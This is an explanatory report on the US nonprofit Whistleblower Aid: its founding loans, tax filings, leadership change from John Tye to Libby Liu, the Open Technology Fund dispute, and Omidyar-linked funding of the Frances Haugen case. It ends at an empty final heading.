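# Whistleblower Aid: funding, governance and leadership

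## How Whistleblower Aid was founded and paid for, 2017–2020

Whistleblower Aid is a nonprofit legal organisation in Washington, DC, that helps government employees and private-sector workers report lawbreaking without breaking the law themselves. John Tye, a former State Department official, and Mark Zaid, a national security lawyer, launched it in September 2017. It became widely known in 2019, when it raised money for the lawyers of the intelligence officer whose complaint about President Trump's call with Ukraine's president set off Trump's first impeachment. Its best-known client since then is Frances Haugen, who gave internal Facebook documents to regulators and the press in 2021.

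In Federal News Network's *New whistleblower non-profit looks to raise protections, lower barriers to legal resources*, Tye offered more than legal advice. Clients who lost their jobs could get help with rent or a mortgage, a job search and counselling, along with coaching for interviews and congressional testimony. The organisation represents most clients free of charge, according to Whistleblower Aid's *We rely on your donations*, and Nonprofit Quarterly reports that it charges a client only when it recovers a monetary award. From 2017 to 2020 it reported no income from its services, so it relied on gifts, grants and loans. It also asks anyone who might one day need its lawyers not to donate, which excludes some likely donors.

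### Legal form and public filings

Whistleblower Aid is the business name of a charity registered as Values United. It is a 501(c)(3) public charity, meaning a US tax-exempt organisation that draws broad public support and whose donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. Such a charity has no owners, so final authority rests with a board of directors, which hires and can dismiss the chief executive, sets that person's pay and decides whether the charity may do business with its own insiders. Directors should stand aside from decisions in which they have a personal stake. That duty mattered from the start because Tye was the charity's chief executive, a board member and a lender to it, and later also its landlord.

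Most available information about the money comes from Form 990, the yearly public return in which a charity reports its income, spending, officers and pay. Three attachments matter for Values United. Schedule L covers loans and other dealings with insiders, Schedule O contains written explanations, and Schedule B lists large donors. The public normally cannot see the donors' names. In the 2019 return, as republished by Siviq, a website that reproduces charities' filings, every donor field is marked "RESTRICTED". Readers can therefore see how much the charity raised but not from whom, unless a funder publishes its own grants, as some Omidyar-linked funders did. Values United also reported that it had no audited financial statements for 2017, 2019 or 2020, so the figures below are its own.

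According to Schedule O of its 2019 return, Whistleblower Aid was incorporated in Louisiana in 2009 as Values United. It stayed inactive, filed no returns for three years running, and automatically lost its tax exemption in 2012. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) restored the exemption with effect from 15 March 2017, and Values United then began operating as Whistleblower Aid. It had started that year with no assets or debts. Sources differ on when the charity was formed. Cause IQ, a commercial database of nonprofits, gives 2009, while InfluenceWatch's *Whistleblower Aid*, a critical profile on a site that covers advocacy groups from a conservative standpoint, gives 2017. The charity contributed to the confusion by entering 2017 as its year of formation on its first return and later changing it to 2009.

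### Tye, Zaid and the founding money

Tye had been a whistleblower himself. He worked on internet policy at the State Department when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents about the agency's surveillance in 2013. Tye helped draft the official response, and he learned from his briefing for the task how much surveillance rested on Executive Order 12333, a Reagan-era order on intelligence gathering. He went public with his concerns in 2014 without releasing classified material. (Nonprofit Quarterly mistakenly places him at the NSA in those years.) He spent $13,000 on lawyers. In Washingtonian's *This Former Whistleblower Is Offering Free Legal Help to Officials*, he said he had been lucky to have the money, the legal training and the contacts. He said he had chosen a nonprofit because the work was in the public interest and foundations ought therefore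 to support it.

Zaid had been Tye's lawyer, and Tye approached him with the idea early in 2017. Press reports name the two as co-founders. Values United's first return listed three directors: Lydia Bean as chair, Tye, and Nusrat Choudhury as treasurer. Neither that return nor those for 2019 and 2020 listed Zaid as a director or officer, so no filing marks the end of his role. By autumn 2019 he was signing appeals as an attorney at Compass Rose Legal Group, a private law firm, while Tye signed as founder and chief executive. Press coverage still described Zaid as a co-founder in November 2019. Values United granted Compass Rose $293,053 in 2019 and $412,642 in 2020 to represent whistleblowers. The firm gave the same suite on Connecticut Avenue as its address.

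Whistleblower Aid started without foundation money. Tye said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *In Wake of MIT-Epstein News, ‘Whistleblower Aid’ Sees Uptick in Informants* (2019), two years after the launch, that he had spent his whole inheritance on the organisation. His maternal grandparents had left him shares in Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's investment company, and he put the cost of the launch at around $1.5 million. The money paid for an encrypted intake system, secure devices for clients, advertisements in the Washington subway, and running costs such as insurance and travel. About 200 people had given a total of some $35,000, and three donors had each given a sum in the low five figures. InfluenceWatch records a 2019 grant of $200,000 from Democracy Fund Voice, an Omidyar-linked funder, which is far larger than any outside gift Tye mentioned.

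The charity recorded Tye's money as a loan, though the Chronicle's account reads as if it were a gift. On the 2017 return, at Siviq's *Values United*, the charity reported borrowing $273,605 from Tye and $300,000 from his father. By the end of 2019 the original principal had reached $338,605 from Tye and $872,000 from his father, and with interest the charity owed the two men $1,512,592. The charity explained in Schedule L that foundations and financial institutions had turned it down, so the chief executive and his family had offered a line of credit, which the board had reviewed and approved.

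These figures do not quite fit what Tye told the Chronicle. His own loans came to less than a quarter of $1.5 million, and he cannot have given the rest outright before 2019, because Values United reported only $33,944 in contributions for 2017 and 2018 together. His estimate is close to what the charity owed him and his father combined, so he may have meant the family's money as a whole, or counted the salary he had not drawn. The difference matters to later donors because a founder's loan, unlike a gift, may have to be repaid from their donations.

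### The crowdfunding for the Ukraine whistleblower's lawyers

On 25 September 2019, less than two weeks after the Chronicle's article, Whistleblower Aid opened a GoFundMe page to raise money for the legal team of the still anonymous intelligence officer in the Ukraine affair. Andrew Bakaj of Compass Rose led the team. Tye, Bakaj and Zaid signed the appeal and promised that any surplus would help other whistleblowers. By mid-November it had raised more than $227,000 from roughly 6,000 people, an average of about $38 each.

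Within weeks, the law firm Tully Rinckey asked the inspector general of the intelligence community to investigate the fundraising. In a letter dated 8 November, the firm wrote on behalf of an unnamed client who, Fox News reported, held a top-secret clearance. It argued that federal employees may not accept gifts they receive because of their official position, and that people were giving because of what the whistleblower, a serving intelligence official, had reported. It added that most donors were anonymous, so foreign nationals or other prohibited donors might be among them. It also objected that the charity was raising money under a name other than the one on its incorporation papers. Bakaj replied, in the Washington Examiner's *‘Money-making enterprise’* (2019), that the fundraising complied with federal law and ethics rules and that his side would cooperate with any proper inquiry.

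The objection about the name is weak, because trading names are ordinary and Values United had declared this one on its 2017 return. The gift question is more serious and depends on who received the benefit. In its letter, Tully Rinckey treated the donations as sizeable gifts to the official. Its managing partner, Anthony Gallo, told the Washington Examiner that the aim was to ensure intelligence officials were not "collecting cash to pay for their expenses" from anonymous or foreign sources. Under the terms of the appeal, donors paid a charity, which was to support the official's lawyers. But free legal representation is very valuable to the person who gets it, so routing the money through a charity does not by itself settle whether the official received a gift. The inspector general's office declined to comment to Fox News, and no ruling has become public. InfluenceWatch says no public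 action followed, though it also gives the sum at issue as $6,000, apparently confusing the number of donors with the number of dollars.

### The accounts from 2017 to 2020

The table combines the yearly totals from *Values United*, a page in the news organisation ProPublica's database of charity returns, with the fuller filings on Siviq. Net assets are what a charity owns minus what it owes, so a negative figure means it owes more than it owns. The 2018 row comes from comparison columns in the 2019 return.

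| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year end | Owed to Tye and his father, with interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $22,398 | $642,115 | -$619,717 | $573,605 |
| 2018 | $11,546 | $128,813 | -$1,725,550 | $1,304,709 |
| 2019 | $1,407,915 | $1,168,132 | -$1,485,767 | $1,512,592 |
| 2020 | $2,458,218 | $2,017,501 | -$1,045,050 | $1,378,339 |

In the first year, Values United spent much of its money on publicity, paying $258,085 to West End Strategy, a communications firm, for advertising and consulting. This was more than eleven times what it raised from donors that year.

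ProPublica lists no return for 2018, and Values United may never have filed a full one. A charity with revenue below $50,000 can instead send the IRS a short electronic notice, Form 990-N, which contains no accounts and which ProPublica leaves out of its database. Revenue of $11,546 would have put Values United below that threshold.

The few available figures for 2018 are inconsistent. Revenue of $11,546 and expenses of $128,813 make a loss of about $117,000, but net assets fell by $1,105,833 between the end of 2017 and the end of 2018, leaving nearly $989,000 unexplained. The balance sheet supports the larger loss. Over the year, the debt to Tye and his father grew by $731,104, unpaid bills and accrued costs grew by $223,008, a new debt of $96,140 appeared, and assets shrank by $55,581. Those four changes account for the whole fall. The expense figure also includes no salaries, although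 Tye was accruing one that year. Most likely, Values United lost about $1.1 million in 2018 and later left the comparison column for that year incomplete. A correction to the 2017 accounts, which recorded no interest on the family's loans, could also explain part of the gap.

Fundraising picked up late in 2019. If Tye's September description of the donors was roughly complete, most of that year's $1.4 million arrived in the final months, when the Ukraine case was in the news every day. Values United had also hired a fundraising adviser, KG Consulting, and attributed $1,137,000 of the year's receipts to work the firm advised on. The crowdfunding and small gifts would roughly account for the remaining $271,000 or so. According to Siviq, work the firm advised on brought in $1,989,970 in 2020, again about four-fifths of all revenue, and the firm's fee was $120,000.

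Values United also came to depend more on large donors. To show that it has broad public support, a charity must add up the amount each of its biggest private donors gave beyond 2% of its total support. For Values United, that excess was $323,188 in the 2019 return and $1,722,725 in the next year's, when it equaled 44% of everything the group had raised since 2017. It still passed comfortably as a public charity, but by 2020 a good part of its income came from a few donors whose names are left out of the public return.

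### Tye's pay and the family's loans

Tye's reported pay was nothing in 2017, $37,885 in 2019 and $627,980 in 2020. The notes in Schedule O explain nearly all of the variation. The board had approved a salary of $197,000 a year, but Tye deferred it through 2017, 2018 and much of 2019 because the charity could not afford it. He began to draw pay in the last quarter of 2019. In 2020 he received a full year's salary of $200,000 plus $427,980 in back pay, and he forgave the rest of what he was owed. Values United later amended the 2020 return (republished at Siviq's *Values United*) to show how much of the money was for earlier work.

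While Tye worked for nothing, as the Chronicle reported, the charity was recording his unpaid salary as a debt. In 2017 it booked $173,671 in officers' pay but paid its officers nothing. That amount is about ten and a half months of a $197,000 salary, which fits a start in February. On the same basis, the backlog had reached roughly $530,000 by the end of 2019, so he gave up about $100,000 of it. Spread over the nearly four years from February 2017, his actual pay comes to around $170,000 a year, less than the board had approved. The $627,980 looks startling on a summary page because it covers more than one year's work.

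Interest on the loans cost Values United $179,399 in 2019 and $160,955 in 2020, and nearly all of it was on money borrowed from the family. The 2020 interest was about 11% of what the charity had owed them at the start of that year. A contractor who had been waiting for payment since 2018 received interest at only a low federal rate. Tye was also the charity's landlord, charging $2,000 a month, and at the end of 2019 it owed him $57,800, or about 29 months' rent. Values United reported that disinterested directors had reviewed his pay with advice from outside counsel, and that the board had approved the loans. The board had three members in 2019, including Tye. In January 2020 the charity amended its articles of incorporation to set out the board's power to govern by majority vote. Simone Grimes joined as treasurer that October, so three of the four directors were then independent.

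During 2020 the principal that Values United owed Tye and his father fell by $275,000. It probably repaid that amount in cash. If so, its payments on old debts to the two men, including the back pay, came to $702,980, or 29% of the year's revenue. At the end of the year it still owed them $915,605 in principal and $462,734 in interest. Siviq's copy of the 2024 return lists the same principal and $1,269,201 in unpaid interest.

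## The change of chief executive in 2021 and Libby Liu's public positions

Tye ran Whistleblower Aid until April 2021, when Libby Liu replaced him as chief executive. He stayed on as an employee and a director, and the charity still owed him and his father money. Liu, a lawyer, had led two nonprofits financed by the US government. She had lost her previous job ten months before she took over, in a dispute over who may dismiss the head of a nonprofit.

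### Radio Free Asia and the Open Technology Fund

Earlier in her career Liu was an assistant district attorney in San Francisco and practised employment law for companies. She also worked in Silicon Valley and at the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. She then joined Radio Free Asia, a nonprofit news company that the US government funds to reach people in East Asia who cannot get uncensored news at home. Her biographies in Whistleblower Aid's *Team* and the Skoll Foundation's *Libby Liu* say she led it for 16 years. Other accounts say 14, which fits her presidency better, since she became president in September 2005 and left in 2019. The longer count may include her earlier time as vice-president for administration and finance.

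In 2012 Liu started the Open Technology Fund (OTF) as a programme inside Radio Free Asia. It funds tools that help people get round censorship and avoid surveillance, and it supported the messaging service Signal and the anonymous browsing network Tor. According to her biographies, more than two billion people use OTF-backed technology every day. NPR's *Falun Gong, Steve Bannon And The Trump-Era Battle Over Internet Freedom* (2021) reports that WhatsApp and Facebook rely on technology that OTF helped develop, and they probably account for most of those users. Far fewer people use the anti-censorship tools.

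OTF became a separate nonprofit in September 2019, with Liu as its first chief executive. It still got all its money from the federal government through the US Agency for Global Media, which oversees Radio Free Asia and the Voice of America.

### The dispute over Ultrasurf

The trouble at OTF began with Ultrasurf, a program that followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, developed to evade internet censorship. Its best-known American advocates were Katrina Lantos Swett, who heads a human rights foundation, and Michael Horowitz, a conservative activist. Swett argued that such tools had been shown to work on a large scale and could bring the internet to millions of people in closed societies, and that OTF had deprived them of funding for nearly a decade.

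OTF had two objections to funding Ultrasurf. It mostly paid for open-source software, whose code outside engineers can search for accidental flaws and deliberate back doors, and Ultrasurf's owners refused to open their code. The owners had also never applied for money through the competitive process that the law required. In March 2020, according to notes of a phone call that NPR obtained, Swett demanded that Liu and OTF's president, Laura Cunningham, fund Ultrasurf, and said she was "very close" to Michael Pack, President Trump's nominee to run the agency. Liu and Cunningham replied that they would welcome an application, but they received none.

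The technical evidence mostly favours Liu's side. A security audit that the State Department commissioned in 2020 concluded that a government with a moderate budget could easily block Ultrasurf across a whole country, and that only a complete redesign would fix this. Robert Destro, then an assistant secretary of state, told NPR that people in the Middle East and Asia had found the program effective, and he suspected that some of the opposition came from hostility to Falun Gong. Under Pack, the agency later awarded Ultrasurf $1.8 million and paid out $249,000. A Voice of America official later found that only four people had used it to reach Voice of America or Radio Free Asia in December 2020 and January 2021. That is a poor test of the software because, as the official pointed out, the product was new, ran only on Windows computers and had not been promoted.

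### Liu's departure and the court rulings

Pack took office in June 2020. On 13 June, three days into his tenure according to *New Trump appointee puts global internet freedom at risk, critics say* (2020), Horowitz went on the online show of Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and urged Pack to fire Liu. Liu announced that she would resign effective July. She later told NPR that she had hoped "to deflect heat" from her colleagues. Pack fired her before then, along with Cunningham and the heads of several broadcasters, and then replaced OTF's board. Some accounts therefore say that she resigned, while others, such as Axios' *In media agency shakeup, conservative groups push for Falun Gong-backed internet tools* (2020), say that Pack fired her.

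OTF and four of its directors, Ryan Crocker, Karen Kornbluh, Ben Scott and Michael Kempner, sued Pack in federal court. (NPR also names Liu and Cunningham as plaintiffs, but the list of parties in an appeal document posted by the law firm Gupta Wessler (2020) does not include them.) Pack relied on Congress's 2016 amendments to the International Broadcasting Act, the statute behind these networks. He read them as giving the agency's head power over the boards and officers of the bodies it funds. OTF argued in a brief, also posted by Gupta Wessler, that the Act had never authorised OTF and that Liu alone had incorporated it, without permission from Congress or the executive branch.

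On 2 July 2020 Chief Judge Beryl Howell declined to block Pack. She described the 2016 changes as profound, though they took up only six pages of a 970-page bill, and found that OTF had not shown enough to justify emergency relief (*Open Tech. Fund v. Pack*, vLex). On 21 July the D.C. Circuit barred the government from removing or replacing OTF's officers or directors while the appeal was pending (*Open Technology Fund v. Michael Pack*, 2020). NPR later wrote that the appeals court had found that Pack overstepped his authority, but this order only preserved the status quo until the court could decide.

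In October, Judge Shana Frost Matini of the D.C. Superior Court, a Trump appointee, ruled against Pack in a suit that the District of Columbia's attorney general had brought under the District's nonprofit law. She held that only the previous board could change OTF's leadership or its own membership, according to NPR's *Judge Finds U.S. Agency for Global Media CEO Broke Law* (2020). Techdirt's *Court Says Trump Appointee Had No Authority To Fire Open Technology Fund* (2020) quotes her reasoning. OTF's bylaws let directors remove a colleague only for cause, by a two-thirds vote and after ten days' notice, and the directors had held no such vote. She also found nothing in the federal Act, as the bylaws incorporated it, that gave Pack the power he claimed.

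The July and October rulings conflicted, and not only because the judges applied different laws. However, Howell was deciding whether to intervene at the start of a case, while Matini decided who the lawful directors were. Matini's ruling vindicated Liu's side, but Liu had resigned and did not return. Cunningham ran OTF instead. Pack left within hours of President Biden's inauguration in January 2021. The following month, OTF received money that had been frozen under Pack, as Schifrin reported in *How a fight over anti-censorship funding became a symbol of Trump administration turmoil*. In a separate dispute, a federal judge ruled in March 2026 that the same agency had unlawfully ended OTF's grant, according to Bloomberg Government's *Open Technology Prevails in Dispute With US Media Agency* (2026).

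### The handover of April 2021

Liu had become a whistleblower herself by then, having filed a complaint in September 2020. In the same affair, Tye represented a State Department official who alleged that the campaign to divert public money to Ultrasurf was a criminal conspiracy. Tye told NPR that lobbyists were steering human rights funding away from proven technologies. NPR published this on 14 April 2021, the month Liu joined Whistleblower Aid.

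The overlap may explain how Tye learned of Liu, a former broadcasting executive, but neither her biography nor his gives a reason for the change of chief executive. Liu also arrived with a personal stake in an existing client's case, because the official's allegations concerned the programme she had run and the people who had forced her out.

Growth is one plausible reason for the handover. Whistleblower Aid's income had risen steeply since 2018, and Liu had long experience of running nonprofits and dealing with Congress. Tye's new title, chief disclosure officer, suggests that he meant to concentrate on clients' disclosures while she managed the organisation. Haugen became a client shortly after Liu arrived, according to The Information's *So You Wanna Be A Whistleblower?*.

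Tye also remained vice-president of the board, so he helped to oversee Liu as a director while working for her as a member of staff. The charity still owed him money he had lent it.

An undated copy of the *Team* page still lists Mark Zaid, the other co-founder, as "Founding Legal Partner". The copy must date from 2022 or later because it mentions an employee who joined that year. It lists Tye as "Founder & Senior Disclosure Officer", a slightly different title from the one in the tax returns.

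### What Tye and Liu earned

The figures below come from ProPublica's summaries of the charity's returns. The last column adds other compensation, which usually covers benefits such as health insurance and pension contributions.

| Year | Tye's reported pay | Liu's reported pay | Both, with other compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $300,000 | $138,461 (from April) | $517,546 |
| 2022 | $244,498 | $211,308 | $540,396 |
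| 2023 | $69,085 | $234,157 | $340,857 |
| 2024 | $90,604 | $246,034 | $387,441 |

In 2021 Tye received one and a half times his $200,000 salary for 2020, although he was chief executive for only the first few months of the year. Back pay from the early years should not account for the increase, since he had forgiven the last of it in 2020. A raise or a bonus would explain it, but ProPublica's summary gives only his total pay. Liu's pay for 2021 was equivalent to an annual salary of between $185,000 and $208,000, depending on when in April she started. The founder was thus earning far more than his successor, and he still earned about $33,000 more than she did in 2022.

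His pay then fell by 72% in one year. He kept his title, so he probably cut his hours, though a pay cut is also possible, since the charity's revenue dropped by about two-thirds at the same time. By 2024 four members of staff earned more than he did. Liu's pay rose by 16% between 2022 and 2024. The second-highest earner in 2024 was Naomi Seligman, who ran communications and advocacy and received $210,749.

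### Their roles in late 2026

Liu still appears to be chief executive. Whistleblower Aid's staff list named her in November 2025, and there is no sign of a successor. Tye was on the board in June 2026, according to Whistleblower Aid's *Board Member* page. It is harder to confirm that he still has his staff job, because the latest evidence for it is the return for 2024.

Neither of them signed Whistleblower Aid's letter of 1 July 2026 to the Senate Judiciary Committee, which Senator Chuck Grassley (2026) attached to his own letter to Meta. Andrew Bakaj, now chief legal counsel, and Kyle Gardiner, senior counsel, signed it. This is weak evidence of who was in charge, since lawyers normally sign letters on behalf of clients, but it shows that Bakaj, the Ukraine whistleblower's lead lawyer, holds a senior post in the organisation.

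### What Liu and Whistleblower Aid have argued about technology companies

In a podcast interview of 5 April 2023, as summarised in Defiance Media's *Whistleblower Legal Defenders* (2023), Liu discussed why whistleblowers need protection, defined them as truth-tellers rather than traitors, and called for stronger protection and support in both government and private companies. The traitor label is an old problem in national security work, and it also matters at technology companies, where managers may treat a report to a regulator as a leak.

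According to the summary of the same episode, Facebook must take responsibility for the effects of its innovations and had early signs that its algorithm was doing harm. The episode also criticised the euphemistic names Facebook gave its teams, such as "social cohesion" for a group studying the company's effect on problems as serious as genocide. The summary does not attribute these points to a speaker, so they may be the host's rather than Liu's.

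Several of Whistleblower Aid's technology clients had jobs that involved finding or studying harm, which helps explain why it thinks insiders are needed. People in such jobs know what a company has learned about its own risks, which regulators and outside researchers can rarely see. Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, went to regulators and Congress in 2022 with allegations that the company had neglected its defences. InfoconDB's conference biography *Libby Liu* describes his disclosure and Haugen's as among the biggest of recent years, and Liu as an advocate for the "responsible use of technology".

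Two later press releases accused institutions of shutting such work down. On 4 December 2023 Whistleblower Aid announced that Harvard had received $500 million from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic organisation of Facebook's founder and his wife, and then "gutted" the first team to examine the internal Facebook files. The client was Joan Donovan, a disinformation researcher who now sits on Whistleblower Aid's board. Harvard Kennedy School disputed her account in a statement, and Liu issued a response under her own name the same day. The headline of the original release puts the gift before the team's closure, but that order does not prove that the gift caused the closure, which was the main point in dispute.

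In the second release, of 18 June 2024, Whistleblower Aid made a similar charge against Airbnb. It said that, according to a client, the company had quietly dismantled a team that investigated members of dangerous organisations using its platform. Whistleblower Aid represented a client in both cases, so its releases are better evidence of what it objects to than of what happened. Both times it objected to broadly the same thing, that an institution had learned about a risk and then got rid of the people studying it.

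In the July 2026 letter about Meta, Whistleblower Aid and an employment law firm, Katz Banks Kumin, wrote that the company had dismissed two researchers, Joshua DeFriez and William Sevedge, after they gave the committee information about risks to children. The lawyers argued that this was retaliation because both men had excellent reviews, each was to their knowledge the only person on his team to lose his job at the time, and Meta could trace which employees had opened the documents that reached Congress. They also wrote that Meta had told DeFriez that a reorganisation had eliminated his role. Their evidence is circumstantial, but it was enough for Grassley to ask Meta for answers by 5 August. Liu had called for stronger protections in 2023, whereas the lawyers were asking Congress to investigate breaches of protections that they believe already exist.

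### The position on AI whistleblowers

Whistleblower Aid explains why it cares about AI whistleblowing in the directory of the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a group that helps AI workers find legal and other support. It calls AI a critical technology that "deserves the public's eye". According to the entry, which dates from 2025 or later, about half of Whistleblower Aid's cases are in technology, but the entry does not specify how many involve AI. The organization offers prospective clients legal, technical, security and media help, and says it would draw on the initiative's experts for AI cases. It no longer offers the financial support that Tye promised at the launch.

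For AI workers, the most important part of the entry may be the limit on the cases Whistleblower Aid accepts. It will consider a matter of significant public interest when it is unclear whether anyone broke the law, but not when nobody suspects a violation. An engineer who believes that a company is releasing a dangerous but entirely legal system might therefore fall outside its remit. New legislation could change that by protecting more kinds of warning. Whistleblower Aid is not a signatory to two coalition letters on AI whistleblower law, from June and December 2025. Organisations stay off joint letters for many reasons, so this is not evidence that it opposes such laws.

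## Omidyar-linked money and the Facebook case

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, reached Whistleblower Aid in spring 2021 through someone she and Tye both knew. She told him she had access to tens of thousands of pages of the company's internal documents and asked for legal protection and a way to release them, according to The New York Times' *Whistle-Blower Says Facebook ‘Chooses Profits Over Safety’*. The documents were the basis for complaints to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what public companies tell investors, and for a series in the Wall Street Journal. Haugen revealed her identity on the television programme 60 Minutes on 3 October 2021 and testified to a Senate panel two days later.

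Whistleblower Aid represented Frances Haugen free of charge. It had started the year with more debts than assets, so it needed outside money to run the case. Some of its money came from organizations linked to Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, who has criticized the large technology companies. Critics soon asked who was behind the campaign.

### What the case cost and who paid

Whistleblower Aid hired three outside law firms, a public relations firm and temporary staff to redact documents for Congress. It also paid for Haugen's flights to Washington. On 22 October 2021, The Washington Post described this spending and called the case "a big gamble" for the nonprofit.

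Tye and Zaid explained some of the costs to Gizmodo in the week of the Senate hearing. The organisation tried to pay experienced lawyers enough that they could take a case without giving up their normal income. It also used media specialists, who coached clients on details such as where to look during a television interview. Haugen's complaints needed expertise in several areas because they covered hate speech, Instagram's effect on teenage girls, the January 6 attack on the Capitol, weak moderation outside English, and what Facebook had told investors about its users and advertising.

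The public paid for part of this through Whistleblower Aid's crowdfunding page, *Support Frances Haugen, Facebook's Whistleblower*, where 1,071 donors gave $67,114, about $63 each, towards a target of $100,000. The appeal must have opened before 3 October, because part of its text still describes the whistleblower as anonymous. It raised less than a third of what the Ukraine appeal had raised two years earlier. As in that appeal, Whistleblower Aid promised to keep any surplus for other clients, but a surplus was unlikely. The Indian newspaper Samaja, citing Politico, reported that Haugen's lawyers were struggling to keep up with the costs despite Omidyar's support.

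Luminate, a philanthropic organisation in Omidyar's group, handled Haugen's press and government relations in Europe. According to The Hill's *Ebay founder funding Facebook whistleblower*, she was due to appear before the British parliament on 25 October and in Belgium and France the following month. Luminate's help went to Haugen rather than Whistleblower Aid, so it does not count towards the charity's income from Omidyar-linked funders.

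Haugen played down her dependence on such help. In *Pierre Omidyar's Financing of the Facebook "Whistleblower" Campaign Reveals a Great Deal*, the journalist Glenn Greenwald (2021) quotes a New York Times report in which she said that, thanks to her Bitcoin wealth, she relied on Omidyar-backed groups "only for travel and similar expenses". According to the same report, donors including those groups were paying the firm that handled her publicity, founded by Bill Burton, a former aide to Barack Obama. Both statements can be true, since Haugen was describing her personal expenses, which were probably much smaller than the cost of the publicity. If Burton's firm was the one Whistleblower Aid had hired, some of the Omidyar money may have reached it through the charity.

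### Omidyar's organisations and their grants

Several of Omidyar's organisations have similar names and purposes, and press reports often confuse them. He and his wife Pam established The Omidyar Group as the umbrella organisation. Omidyar Network, which makes grants and investments, calls itself a venture of that group. The group founded Luminate, according to Fast Company's *Meet the tech billionaire behind the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen* (2021).

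Democracy Fund is a private foundation, a charity that makes grants and is usually funded by one person or family. Democracy Fund Voice is its sister organisation, according to Grantable's *Democracy Fund Voice Inc*, and its 501(c)(4) tax status leaves it freer to lobby. Joe Goldman, who founded Democracy Fund, worked as a director of Omidyar Network from 2011 to 2014, according to InfluenceWatch's *Democracy Fund Voice*. InfluenceWatch's profile of Whistleblower Aid places Democracy Fund Voice in Omidyar's network of advocacy and philanthropic groups.

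These two sister bodies gave all the grants to Whistleblower Aid that funders' own records confirm:

| Funder | Amount | Year or period |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy Fund Voice | $200,000 | 2019 |
| Democracy Fund | $300,000 | December 2020 to November 2022 |
| Democracy Fund | $200,000 | December 2022 to November 2023 |
| Democracy Fund | $200,000 | December 2023 to November 2024 |
| Democracy Fund | $200,000 | December 2024 to November 2025 |

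The five grants total $1.1 million, all for general operating support, which Whistleblower Aid could spend on any part of its work. The first grant appears in a tax return in ProPublica's database. The recipients and amounts in that return match InfluenceWatch's list of Democracy Fund Voice's grants for that year. Democracy Fund's *Grants Database* lists the other four.

The 2019 grant probably arrived late in the year, because Tye had mentioned no outside gift of that size in September. It equalled about 14% of the charity's revenue for 2019. The return listed 31 grants totalling $7.37 million, the largest by far being $2,050,000 to Defending Democracy Together for a project called Republicans for the Rule of Law. Democracy Fund Voice's stated reasons for the grant to Whistleblower Aid concerned federal employees who face retaliation for exposing government wrongdoing, not technology companies.

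### Who gave the $150,000?

News reports in October 2021 focused on a smaller sum, $150,000 given to Whistleblower Aid in 2020, but disagreed about who gave it. Newser's *Frances Haugen's Fight Has a Billionaire Backer* (2021) credits Luminate. The Week's *The founder of eBay is reportedly helping Frances Haugen take on Facebook* credits Omidyar's foundation, The Hill credits Omidyar himself, and others have named Omidyar Network. All of these reports are based on one Politico article, so they cannot corroborate one another.

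Democracy Fund is the most likely source of the reported $150,000 gift. Its $300,000 grant ran for two years from December 2020. If it paid the grant in equal yearly instalments, the first would match the reported gift in both amount and year. A reporter could also fairly have called Democracy Fund "Omidyar's foundation". A separate gift from Luminate or Omidyar Network is still possible. Omidyar Network's published list of current investments, which covers approvals up to March 2024, does not include Whistleblower Aid, but the list leaves out prior grants, so a gift completed years earlier would not appear.

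The answer affects how large Omidyar's share looks. Whistleblower Aid reported $2,456,963 in contributions for 2020, and $150,000 is about 6% of that. But US accounting rules normally require a charity to record an unconditional grant in full when the funder promises it. Recorded that way, the Democracy Fund grant would be about 12% of the year's contributions, and a separate $150,000 would raise the share to about 18%.

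On any of these figures, other donors gave most of the money. By the end of 2020, the charity's biggest private donors had given $1,722,725 above the 2% threshold used in the test of public support. Known Omidyar-linked grants up to then came to $650,000 at most, counting the $150,000 as a separate gift. More than $1 million of the excess must have come from other large donors, or from Omidyar gifts that are not in any public record.

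Omidyar's share seems to have grown again as the charity's income fell. Democracy Fund's December 2024 grant equaled about 15% of Whistleblower Aid's revenue for that year.

### The argument over billionaire backing

Politico wrote on 20 October 2021 that Omidyar's support gave Haugen "an edge that many corporate whistleblowers lack", and that there was big money on every side of the technology debate in Washington. It also traced a less direct connection through the Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group that receives Omidyar money. Burton ran public affairs for the group, and Haugen had appeared on its podcast that month.

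Vigjilenca Abazi, a fellow at the Government Accountability Project, which defends whistleblowers, also thought Haugen's position unusual. The Jakarta Post's *Facebook whistleblower sits atop publicity juggernaut* (2021) quotes her as saying that it was "definitely not a David versus Goliath situation", meaning that Haugen was far better organised than most whistleblowers and so had more power.

On the day of Politico's article, Omidyar Network published a post supporting technology whistleblowers. It thanked those who had "called out Big Tech for its bad behavior" and argued that they helped policymakers restrain the companies' power. Whistleblower Aid had already told Gizmodo that it depended on donors, sometimes institutions but often individuals who gave small amounts. In the same interview, Zaid advised whistleblowers to make sure the people guiding them "don't have an agenda of their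 own", and said that lawyers have an ethical duty to protect their clients' interests.

Greenwald took the funding as evidence that a few billionaires were paying for a campaign to control what people may say online, in the name of fighting disinformation and extremism. He argued that Haugen was the campaign's latest public face. He based his case partly on his experience at The Intercept, the news site that he co-founded and Omidyar financed. By his account, Omidyar never interfered with its journalism in eight years, even when Greenwald attacked causes and groups that Omidyar supported. But Greenwald believes that the site's editors, who had high salaries and few comparable jobs to go to, learned what would please their only important funder and hired and published accordingly.

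This is a plausible account of how a donor can have influence without giving orders, so a lack of instructions from Omidyar would not rule out his influence. But Greenwald applies it to projects with an "exclusive or primary funder". Whistleblower Aid had many other donors, and losing Omidyar's grants would have hurt it without closing it. Greenwald also calls Omidyar the major financial supporter of Haugen's whole legal and publicity network, which the known grants to the charity do not establish. He also wrongly said that Zaid led Whistleblower Aid, where Liu had been chief executive for six months.

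His argument is stronger for the publicity than for the legal work. American professional rules forbid lawyers to let a third party who pays them direct their judgement, but no such rule binds publicists or government relations staff. In Europe, Luminate, an Omidyar organisation, was arranging Haugen's contacts with the press and governments. Her stops included London, where lawmakers were considering a bill on harmful online content. A funder with views on regulation could have influenced which officials she met and which of her findings got the most attention. Whether Luminate did so is unknown, and Haugen had her own reasons for wanting to change Facebook.

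### What the dates show

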